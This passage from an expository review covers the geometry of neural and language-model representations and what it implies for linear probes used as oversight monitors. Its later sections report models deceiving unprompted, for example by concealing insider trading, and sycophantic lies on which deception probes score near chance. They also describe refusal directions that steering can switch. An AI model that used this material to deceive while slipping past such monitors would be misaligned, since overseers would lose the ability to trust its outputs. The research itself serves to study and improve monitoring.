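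Bernardi and colleagues also measured how many variables a flat boundary could read. There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. The shattering dimensionality is a linear decoder's average accuracy over these splits. It was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas before the picture appeared and rose to about 0.88 afterwards. The decoder could read almost every split, including those that meant nothing in the task, but it generalized across conditions for very few of them.

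The result was even clearer in a small artificial network, which the team trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders could recover all 35 splits of the digits into two groups of four from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%. But only the decoders for the two splits the network had learned to report generalized across conditions. A probe can therefore pass an ordinary held-out test for a property the network never had to represent.

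A code can be high-dimensional and still let a probe generalize. The four combinations of s and b again lie on a square, with b on the first axis and s on the second. A probe for b trained only on cases where the model says "true" works equally well where it says "false", but no linear probe can read the mismatch between s and b. Adding a third axis with the value ε·s·b makes the mismatch readable for any ε above zero. The direction for b becomes (1, 0, ε) when the model says "true" and (1, 0, −ε) when it says "false". If ε is 0.5, the cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.6, and the probe trained on one half still classifies the other half correctly, but with only 60% of the separation. If ε is 1, the four points form a regular tetrahedron. Linear probes can produce all 16 labellings of these points, but a probe for b trained on one half is at chance on the other.

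Bernardi and colleagues use a parallelism score to measure how well such directions line up. The codes they recorded resembled the moderately distorted square. A code with a separate straight axis for each variable could have generalized as well as the recorded codes, but it would have had a lower shattering dimensionality.

There is some evidence that this geometry matters for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalization for context fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in the three areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by an estimated 5 to 7 points, but the uncertainty was much wider and the drop was not significant. The difference in significance therefore overstates the contrast between the two measures.

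Two networks can also perform a task equally well with different codes. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, studied two monkeys that had learned to repeat or switch their previous choice according to a visual cue. In one monkey, while the cue was visible, a decoder trained to read its shape in some conditions also worked in others. The rule could be decoded too, but it did not generalize in this way. In the other monkey, only the rule generalized. The monkeys were equally accurate, but their reaction times followed different patterns that matched their codes. Artificial networks trained to the same accuracy differed in a similar way, depending on how quickly they had learned. A probe's cross-condition results may therefore not hold when a developer replaces the model with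 another of equal ability.

### From points to whole manifolds

In these examples each condition was a single point. A real concept covers many different texts, so its activations form a manifold, and a reliable probe has to put the whole manifold on the correct side. Chung and colleagues define manifold capacity, the measure that was higher in the trained mice, as follows:

1. Take P manifolds, one per category, in a space with N dimensions.
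2. Label each whole manifold "yes" or "no" at random.
3. Check whether a flat boundary can put every point of every manifold on its correct side.
4. Increase P until this usually fails. The capacity is the value of P/N at that limit.

If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, as Cover's formula implies for large N. If each manifold is instead a flat sheet that extends without limit in D directions, the probe's weights must be perpendicular to every direction in every sheet. This uses up D dimensions per sheet, so the capacity falls to 2/(1 + 2D). For manifolds of limited size that fit in D dimensions, the capacity lies between these two values, however strongly the manifolds curve.

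The number of moderate-sized manifolds a linear probe can separate depends on their radius relative to their distance from the origin, and on how many dimensions they spread over. The formula that Chung and colleagues derive implies that a probe on 4,096-entry activations could separate about 8,200 randomly labelled points. That number falls to about 2,400 if each point becomes a ten-dimensional ball with a radius 0.3 times its distance from the origin, to about 700 if the radius equals that distance, and to 390 if the balls become unlimited ten-dimensional sheets. Chung and Abbott point out that small manifolds with many dimensions can be as easy to separate as large ones with few.

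The relevant dimension of a manifold is often much smaller than its number of axes. Chung and colleagues calculate it from anchor points, the points of each manifold that determine where the best boundary lies. In one example, an ellipsoid extends along 200 axes, but 190 of them are only a tenth as long as the other ten. When the ellipsoid is small, its effective dimension is about 14. Thin extra dimensions therefore make it only slightly harder for a linear probe to separate manifolds.

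By these numbers, a probe for one concept should rarely run out of capacity. Even if a monitor handles several hundred topics, each with a harmful and a harmless manifold, the total may be well within the limit. But the theory assumes that the manifolds point in random directions and have random labels. Harmful and harmless requests about the same topic probably have similar activations, so their hulls may overlap even when there are few categories. Capacity also doesn't measure how well a probe works on topics missing from its training data, so cross-condition generalization is the better measure for those.

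### The chord and the arc

Noise can mix the examples of two classes even if their hulls do not overlap. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) analyzes how curvature affects this mixing, to explain why probes for attributes such as gender score perfectly on some data and close to chance on other data.

Suppose two classes are centred at different points on a sphere of curvature k, which has a radius of 1/√k. The distance between them along the surface is the arc length r. A linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between the centres, the chord:

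c = (2/√k) · sin(√k · r/2)

However long the arc, the chord can't exceed the sphere's diameter, 2/√k. If the noise along the chord has standard deviation σ, the best linear probe has an AUROC of approximately

Φ(c / (√2 · σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For example, suppose the curvature is 1, the arc length is π and the noise is 1. The classes are then at opposite poles of the sphere, so the chord is 2 and a linear probe's AUROC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. An ideal detector that measured distance along the arc with the same noise would reach Φ(2.22), or about 0.99. If the curvature is 4, the sphere has half the radius, and the highest AUROC a linear probe can reach falls to 0.76.

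A nonlinear probe would not necessarily raise the score from 0.92 to 0.99. Hai and Li tested a kernel classifier and a small neural network, both of which can learn curved boundaries, on synthetic spheres with noise in all directions. These probes recovered almost none of the gap, and neither beat the linear probe where the gap was substantial. Even an oracle that knew the true sphere, moved each point onto it and measured exact arc distances did no better. In one case the two scores were 0.934 and 0.933.

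If two classes are equally noisy in every direction around their centres, the best possible boundary is the flat one halfway between them, whether or not the centres lie on a sphere. No detector can therefore exceed 0.92 in the example above, because the noise has already destroyed the information needed to reach 0.99.

A curved readout can gain more when noise mostly moves activity along the surface. This may be true of the head-direction ring, because activity that strayed from the ring tended to return to it. Hai and Li did not test whether language models have this kind of noise around their concept manifolds.

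The ceiling is also a smaller disadvantage for a curved code than the comparison with the arc suggests. If a network's activity has to stay within a sphere of a given size, a straight code can't place two classes further apart than the sphere's diameter either.

### Diluted labels

Dilution had a much larger effect in the language models that Hai and Li studied. Suppose that only a fraction p of the texts contain any sign of the attribute, such as the word "man" or "woman". The other texts are neutral, and their labels are random. Even with perfectly separated classes and p = 0.3, the AUROC then depends on three kinds of positive–negative pair:

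- In 9% of pairs, both texts carry the signal, and the probe always ranks them correctly.
- In 42%, one text carries the signal and the other is neutral. The neutral text scores in the middle, so the ranking is again correct.
- In 49%, both texts are neutral, and the probe is right half the time.

The total is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. For classes whose centres are s standard deviations apart, the general formula is

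AUROC = p² · Φ(s/√2) + 2p(1 − p) · Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − p)²/2

A nonlinear probe can't beat this limit if the neutral texts are centred midway between the classes and all three groups have the same normally distributed noise. In that case, a higher linear score always means a higher probability of a positive label, so no other ranking of the texts can do better. If the neutral texts are off-centre, a nonlinear probe may do slightly better.

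A mediocre score may reflect poor labels rather than a weak probe. Suppose a developer labels whole conversations as deceptive, but the model's activations show signs of deception in only 30% of the examples. An AUROC of 0.75 could then be close to the best any classifier can achieve, and raising it would take better labels, not a more complex probe.

Hai and Li tested their predictions on synthetic data, where they knew the true geometry, and on six language models: BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. They probed each model for gender, race, religion and age, which gives 24 combinations of model and attribute.

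| Prediction | Synthetic data | Six language models |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature ceiling | Chord formula correct to within 0.013 AUROC | Not tested |
| Dilution law | Correct to within 0.006 in 35 settings | Typical error 0.015, with a worst case of 0.048 |
| No gain from nonlinear probes | None exceeded the dilution limit or beat the linear probe on strongly curved spheres | Gains above 0.005 in 4 of 144 comparisons |
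| Minimum detectable signal | Correct slope, but trained probes needed about twice the predicted fraction | Similar pattern |

When every text contained a marker, all 24 probes had an AUROC of 1.000. When only 30% did, with 300 texts, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, below the predicted limit of 0.755 because the probes had limited training data. Nonlinear probes usually did worse than linear ones, with a median drop in AUROC of 0.068 for the kernel classifier and 0.015 for the neural network. They did better in four cases, three of them in BERT-base, where the linear probes fell furthest below the predicted limit.

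The good fit of the dilution law mainly confirms the arithmetic of mixing labelled and unlabelled cases. Hai and Li created the dilution themselves by adding neutral sentences with random labels, and the markers were so easy to separate that the predicted curve was almost the same for every model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the geometry of the models, and none about concepts as subtle as deception.

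Sentences without explicit markers can also carry associations that a probe picks up. A gender probe trained only on sentences with explicit markers also ranked unmarked sentences about professions by gender stereotype, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.87. When the team made the labels of neutral sentences agree with the stereotype 75% of the time, the score no longer fell to 0.5 as the markers became rare, but levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69. In natural data, a probe may therefore score above the dilution limit by using such associations, without detecting the intended property.

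A probe with a perfect AUROC on fully marked text can lose much of its safety margin with little change in the score. The AUROC is above 0.997 once the classes are four standard deviations apart, so it can't distinguish a separation of 8 from one of 40, and the models' separations covered that whole range. When the team had a language model paraphrase the test sentences, the separation fell by about half, but the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher.

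A score near 0.5 may only mean that the test was too small. If a probe has no information, its AUROC on n held-out examples, half of them positive, varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). With 300 examples this is 0.033, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting a real signal only if the true AUROC is at least 0.58. Under the dilution law, that requires signs of the concept in about 9% of the examples, even if the classes are perfectly separated. With 1,000 examples, the requirement falls to about 5%. These thresholds assume an optimal probe and a single held-out set. Reusing the same examples in cross-validation makes chance results more variable. When Hai and Li treated five random splits of the same data as independent tests, noise passed as a real signal 22–37% of the time instead of 5%.

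## Which shapes have been found in language models

Language models contain the loops and arcs we would expect from the brain recordings, but a shape in a plot may be a by-product of the training text. To show that a model uses a shape, researchers have to change an activation's position on the shape and check whether the output changes to match.

### Weekdays and months

The first well-known shapes found in language models were circles for weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the part of each activation that a group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days and the months lay in calendar order around circles. The radius varied with the intensity of the feature, so the full shape was closer to a cone, like the shape formed by head-direction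 activity in mice during non-REM sleep.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the position of "Monday" on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore holds most of the information about the day that later layers use. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing.

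*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers these questions by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The sum was in place after layer 18, while a circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the final token until layers 22–25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14 and never output a month.

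The two studies are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the input day, which the circle stores, while Feucht and colleagues examined the arithmetic, which happens elsewhere. A shape that affects the computation at one token and layer may not affect it at another.

The circle also seems less continuous than it looks. On a continuous scale of time, late Tuesday would lie partway to Wednesday, and Engels and colleagues did see shifts in that direction. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane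 changed it by one to two hours.

As prompts became less certain between two days, activations moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it into the gap between those days. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. It changed more smoothly when they steered close to the output. A smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days therefore does not show that the points between them represent anything in the model. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous variable such as colour may behave differently.

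Gupta and colleagues also studied weekdays in ordinary web text. Activations for the same day were spread over 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of the spread came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the spread to 0.23. A probe can therefore use the same direction to separate Monday from Tuesday in every context, but its best threshold changes with the context.

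### Numbers and the addition module

Llama-3.1-8B represents a number on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On each circle, the angle gives the remainder after division by the period. The number 17 is at position 1 on the period-2 circle, position 2 on the period-5 circle and position 7 on the period-10 circle. Similarly, a group of grid cells represents a position within a repeating lattice.

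The circles with short periods help the model tell neighbouring numbers apart. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that handle odd and even sums, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the correct answer.

The evidence that the model uses these circles is strong. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer, add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on one circle. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

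Feucht and colleagues also used directions found from plain addition to steer the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This shows that the tasks share a code, but the circles had to be enlarged to ten times their natural size for the steering, which put them far off the manifold. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of the work, acknowledges in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that this leaves the explanation incomplete. The team also studied only one model in depth.

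*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in how numbers are represented in transformers, older recurrent networks and word embeddings. But a linear classifier can sort numbers by remainder in only some of these, and the paper proves that a clear period is necessary for this but not sufficient. A circle in averaged data therefore does not guarantee that a probe can read individual cases.

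A probe for one concept can also find a shape that belongs to a related concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be reading the product 21 instead. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in three models doing addition and multiplication. They removed the directions of related concepts and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger or weaker.

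Without any preprocessing, 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept were decodable. The best-supported shapes were tori and ribbons, which are helices whose radius changes with the number. But of the 1,330 cases with a verdict, 81% had shapes that seemed to come from related concepts, and only 46 passed all the tests for decodability, shape, ownership and effect on the output. The thresholds were strict, and a quantity that follows entirely from another will usually fail the ownership test. Still, high accuracy alone would not have distinguished a concept's own shape from one that came from a related concept. A monitor has the same problem if its probe detects a property that accompanies the target in the training data but not in use.

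### How a model compares two curves

Researchers have traced a curved code most completely in line-breaking, from how the model builds it to the decision it supports. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and decide whether the next word fits. Because it receives tokens rather than characters, it must also learn how long each token is.

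A linear probe predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² corresponds to a typical error of about five characters, the same as Gurnee and colleagues found with a classifier that had a separate output for each count. But the average activations for the 150 counts trace a twisting curve, and it takes six axes to contain 95% of their variance. A linear probe can thus read a strongly curved code accurately, so its success reveals little about the code's shape.

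The model breaks a line in five steps:

1. **Count the characters.** Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, add up the token lengths. Each head in the first layer contributes an almost straight piece, and the pieces add up to a curve. Heads in the next layer sharpen it.
2. **Store the line width.** The token that marks the end of an earlier line represents that line's width on a similar curve.
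3. **Rotate and compare.** Some heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond most when the line is nearly full.
4. **Combine several heads.** Each head peaks at a different number of remaining characters, so together they give a precise estimate.
5. **Compare with the next word.** The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular axes. A flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't.

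To see how the rotation works, suppose that both curves are plain circles. A count of i is at the point (cos ci, sin ci), where c sets how far apart the counts are, and a width of k is at (cos ck, sin ck). An attention head multiplies each activation by a matrix and takes the dot product of the results. If its matrices rotate the count forward by an angle cε, the dot product is

cos(c(k − i − ε))

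This depends only on k − i, the number of characters remaining, and peaks when that number is ε. The same head therefore works for lines of any width. In the model's activations, matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, but after the head's matrices transformed them, the similarity was close to 1, with the offset that the formula requires.

This comparison would not work if the model represented the numbers along a straight line, because the dot product of two representations would then be proportional to the product of the numbers. That product is 1,520 for 38 characters in a 40-character line and 6,000 for 60 characters in a 100-character line, even though only the 40-character line is nearly full.

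One attention head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, because its response rises and then falls as that number changes. A head studied by Gurnee and colleagues gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity, as cells with different preferred headings do in the head-direction system.

The flat boundary in the last step had an AUROC of 0.91 on real text. So the model starts with a strongly curved code and ends with one that suits a flat boundary, at the point where it has to make a yes-or-no choice. Similarly, the trained mice's visual responses became easier to separate for the categories they had to tell apart.

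Interventions confirm that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the curve. On a line with 42 characters, the team replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, changing the activation only along the curve's six axes. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing those axes mainly hurt the model's predictions where a line break came next. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a more limited effect from removing a fitted helix. Errors changed little within the main range of line widths but grew for wider lines. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained only 18% of the variation in the original model.

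### Dimensions against resolution

The count curve has six axes because the model must tell neighbouring counts apart without using too much of its activation space. Models rescale their activations, so suppose that every count lies on a sphere of radius 1 centred on the origin. A loop on this sphere can be made longer by combining several waves of equal strength, and each added wave requires two more axes. The table compares such loops with a straight line that crosses the same sphere.

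| Shape | Axes | Distance between neighbouring counts (1 to 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Loop with two waves | 4 | 0.066 |
| Loop with three waves | 6 | 0.090 |

With six axes, neighbouring counts are nearly seven times as far apart as on the line. With 150 axes, all the counts could be perpendicular to each other and 1.41 apart, but this would take up space the model needs for other information.

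Fitting a long path into a few axes also makes it ripple, so that similarity falls and then rises again as points get farther apart along the path. On the six-axis loop, cosine similarity falls to zero for counts 19 apart and to −0.44 for counts 31 apart, but rises back to just above zero for counts 53 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its close neighbours and repelled the rest. If a monitor scores inputs by their similarity to a known example, ripples like these could give a distant case a higher score than a closer one.

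### Distance along the curve

Cosine similarity can still be a good guide to small differences. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) assume that each value of a concept has its own direction and that similar values have similar directions. Under these assumptions, the representation must have the same basic form as the concept, so a range becomes a curve with two ends and a cycle becomes a loop.

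They add the assumption that, for nearby values a distance d apart, cosine similarity is a decreasing function g(d²). Lengths then follow in three steps:

1. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are a distance √(2 − 2s) apart.
2. For small d, s is approximately 1 + g′(0)·d², where g′(0) is negative. The distance between the vectors is therefore √(−2g′(0))·d.
3. Adding up many small steps gives the length of any path:

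length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept

Distance along the manifold is proportional to distance in the concept, even if similarity rises and falls over longer ranges. Neighbouring counts are 2.16 times as far apart on the six-axis loop as on the plain circle.

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on dates and colours in an OpenAI embedding model and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. Distances along the curve matched the calendar well for dates (a correlation of 0.97) and the colour wheel less clearly. The years were in almost perfect order but unevenly spaced. Their spacing fit a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Equal steps in a probe's score for a graded concept could similarly represent unequal steps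 in severity.

This study observed the shapes but did not test whether the models use them. It also depended on guessing the right measure of distance for each concept, which is easy for dates but much harder for emotions.

### The case for straight directions

One objection to curved codes is that transformers read their activations through linear maps. Every attention head and neuron begins by taking weighted sums of an activation's entries, so a model should store information in a form that weighted sums can recover, and a direction is the simplest choice. Treating features as directions has also worked well in practice. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that features represented as directions underlie causal explanations of how models write poems and answer simple questions.

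But a weighted sum can also read a curved code, and can read more from it than from a straight one, as in the earlier example of seven risk levels. Modell and colleagues make the same point for polynomials. If a code has axes for z, z² and z³, it traces a curve as z varies, and weighted sums of its coordinates can give any cubic function of z. So when later layers read a code with linear maps, a single direction suits them if they need only one steadily rising quantity, and a curve suits them if they need several different functions of the variable. Attention heads can also multiply two linear readings together, which is how Claude 3.5 Haiku compares its two curves.

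If later layers use weighted sums to read a concept, a linear probe can usually do the same, which would explain why linear probes so often succeed.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "linear". Chris Olah, in an essay edited by Adam Jermyn for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argues that a representation is linear if the model combines features by adding their vectors and a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. Neither property limits a feature to one dimension. The weekday cone can have both properties, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the tip giving the intensity.

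On this definition, a probe for one fixed property, such as "Tuesday", can still use one direction because that property is a single ray of the cone, but no single direction represents "day of the week". Evidence that models add features together therefore supports Olah's kind of linearity, but not the claim that each concept has only one dimension.

### How far the comparison with brains goes

Some of the argument from brains is mathematics that holds for any network, such as the reason a cyclic variable forms a loop. De and Chaudhuri's calculation of how many axes a code needs also holds for any network, because it depends only on how similar the responses to different values are.

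The line-breaking study allows a rough check of that calculation, which gives six axes for 95% of the variance when the response is bell-shaped, the average is subtracted, and σ is between about 10 and 12 characters on a scale of 150. Such a response is 23 to 29 characters wide at half its height. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to different character counts, two of which were active at about 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The widths are similar, but the match is only approximate because the count is not circular and the features for higher counts are wider.

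Other parts of the comparison are only analogies. Gurnee and colleagues compare their features to place cells, which fire at particular locations, and to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. But those are physical cells, while the features come from a tool that divides the curve into pieces. The reasons for the shapes may differ too. The head-direction circuit pulls stray activity back to its ring, while months may form a circle simply because neighbouring months appear in similar texts, which is the explanation in Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*. So the brain recordings are a good reason to look for curvature in a model, but they can't establish which of its concepts are curved.

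Most of the curved shapes found so far represent ordered, cyclic or spatial variables, such as numbers, dates, colours and positions, though some studies also find them in a model's beliefs about probabilities. Goodfire shows a less typical curve of words that rhyme with "-ore", though it is also ordered, from perfect rhymes to poor ones. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features and found few other multi-dimensional shapes that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

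Researchers can also test a variable much more easily when they already know its order, so these examples are probably biased towards such variables. An arc is still a reasonable guess for graded concepts. Deception and refusal have no obvious natural order, so the examples give little reason to expect either a curve or a single direction for them.

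## Whether deception, refusal and other oversight concepts are single directions

A deception probe can pass its developer's tests and then score close to chance on a new kind of lie. Four quite different situations can produce this result:

1. The model represents deception along one direction, but the probe learned something else, such as a topic that went with deception in the training data.
2. The model uses a flat subspace with several axes, and the direction that separates lies from honest answers depends on the context.
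3. The concept lies on a curved manifold, so its direction turns as its value changes.
4. The model has several distinct concepts that people call by the same word.

An AUROC alone can't tell these apart. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

| Possibility | Directions estimated in different contexts | One linear probe trained on many contexts | Intermediate cases |
|---|---|---|---|
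| One direction | Agree, apart from sampling noise | Works in new contexts | Lie on the line between the extremes |
| Flat subspace | Are different mixtures of a few shared axes | Works in new contexts if one axis is common to all | Lie on a line within each context |
| Curved manifold | Turn steadily as the concept's value rises | May find a threshold but misjudge values outside its training range | Lie on an arc, away from that line |
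| Several concepts | Have little in common | Can work in its training contexts but fails in new ones | Have no common scale |

A probe can work on every kind of lie it was trained on even if the model has no general concept of lying. Suppose there are seven kinds of lie with seven perpendicular directions, and each kind is eight standard deviations from honest answers along its own direction. A probe for one kind is then at chance on the other six. But if the noise is the same in every direction, adding the seven directions together gives a single probe that separates every kind from honest answers by 8/√7, or about 3, standard deviations, with an AUROC of 0.98. Success on a kind of lie that was missing from the training data is much better evidence of a shared direction than success on the kinds that were included.

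### Refusal

Refusal was long the best example of a concept with a single direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Moving activations along the difference between the two averages changed whether chat models refused, so one direction can control refusal, but other directions might too.

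Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions that control refusal by optimising vectors for their effect on the model's answers. They found cones of such directions, where a cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular vectors in non-negative amounts. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal. Two perpendicular directions can therefore both control the same behaviour.

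The effect got weaker as the team added dimensions, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones. Even when two directions were perpendicular, weakening activity along one reduced activity along the other in later layers. However, the team found several directions that barely affected each other in this way, which suggests that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal.

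A cone is part of a flat subspace, so these results support several straight axes rather than a curve. They are also more informative about steering than about monitoring, because optimisation selects directions for their effect on the output. The model's normal activity may hardly vary along some of these directions, in which case a probe along them would detect little.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) started instead from the models' normal activity and computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that were incomplete, that the model could not fulfil, or that treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity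 between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. The safety categories formed one cluster and most of the others formed another.

A cosine of 0.5 between two categories' directions could simply reflect a shared direction away from the particular benign prompts used, rather than a shared "refusal" component. For nearly all the categories, the team subtracted the same average for benign prompts. If the averages for two refusal categories and the benign average are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the benign corner are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5.

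The steering results are better evidence that the categories share something. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised refusals of inappropriate requests to between 92% and 100%, and refusals of benign requests to between 93% and 100%. Rates this close to the maximum could hide differences between the directions, but at lower steering strengths the trade-off between refusing inappropriate requests and refusing benign ones was also similar. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it wasn't human, while the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

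In at least one exception, steering Qwen-7B with the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%, as they were without steering.

Features found with a sparse autoencoder may explain the similar effects. The categories share a small core of these features, and each also has features for its own style or subject. Further tests showed that refusals of incomplete or unsupported requests depend partly on components that the safety direction misses.

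According to Joad and colleagues, Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for recognising harm from one for carrying out a refusal. A monitor for misuse has to use the harm direction rather than the refusal direction, because the requests that matter most are the harmful ones that the model does not refuse.

### Truth and negation

The clearest case of a flat subspace is the truth of simple statements. Early truth probes often failed on negated statements such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, traced this to a two-dimensional subspace that they found in several models. One axis, g, separates true statements from false ones in general. The other, p, also separates them, but reverses for negated statements. The direction from false to true is therefore

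- g + p for affirmative statements
- g − p for negated statements

This is the same geometry as in the earlier example with a third axis ε·s·b, where ε is now the length of p divided by the length of g. If g and p are perpendicular, the cosine between the two truth directions is (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²). When ε is above 1, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones.

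*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which implies an ε of about 1.56. As expected, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction g reached 0.954 on the negated statements. A developer who saw only the first probe's failure might have concluded that the model has no general representation of truth.

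The lie detector that Bürger and colleagues built on the general direction was 95% accurate on simple lies and 82% accurate on more realistic ones. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the reply to a reader's question acknowledges that the general direction might be a combination of other features. If so, it could still fail on some new kind of statement.

Vicidomini also tested whether truth might be represented as an angle, with statements rotating from true to false. A score based on the angle had an AUROC of 0.928, slightly below the 0.938 of a single straight axis, and Vicidomini withdrew the idea. This is one of the few direct tests of a non-linear shape for an oversight concept, but it used only statements that were either true or false, so it could not have detected a curve running through intermediate degrees of confidence.

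Another of Vicidomini's results is weaker than it looks. On a mixture of two datasets, logistic regression scored 0.841, while the main axis of the differences between true and false statements scored only 0.638. Vicidomini takes gaps like this as evidence that truth has more than one dimension, but logistic regression also reads only one direction, because it produces a single weighted sum. It may have found a better direction, for example by cancelling noise as in the two-entry example at the start.

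Models also may not represent "true" and "false" as opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the directions for "is true" and "is false" spanned close to two full dimensions in 16 models. A low score on a truth probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the statement as false.

### Different kinds of deception

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so a deception monitor needs more than a truth probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on a model instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested it in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, for example by concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers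 cautioned that this was still not enough for a robust defence.

If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones. The probe catches about 97 of these but also flags about 1,000 honest responses, so only about one flag in 11 is correct.

The good transfer suggests that some forms of deception share a direction. But other forms do not seem to share it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and on several kinds of lie. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type of truth worked well on the other four. On two kinds of lie, however, the probes were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55:

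- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answers a question, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie.

The inverted case shows how one word can refer to two concepts. A probe for false statements and a probe for violated expectations should give opposite answers there. A probe trained on the inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it mostly ranked them backwards.

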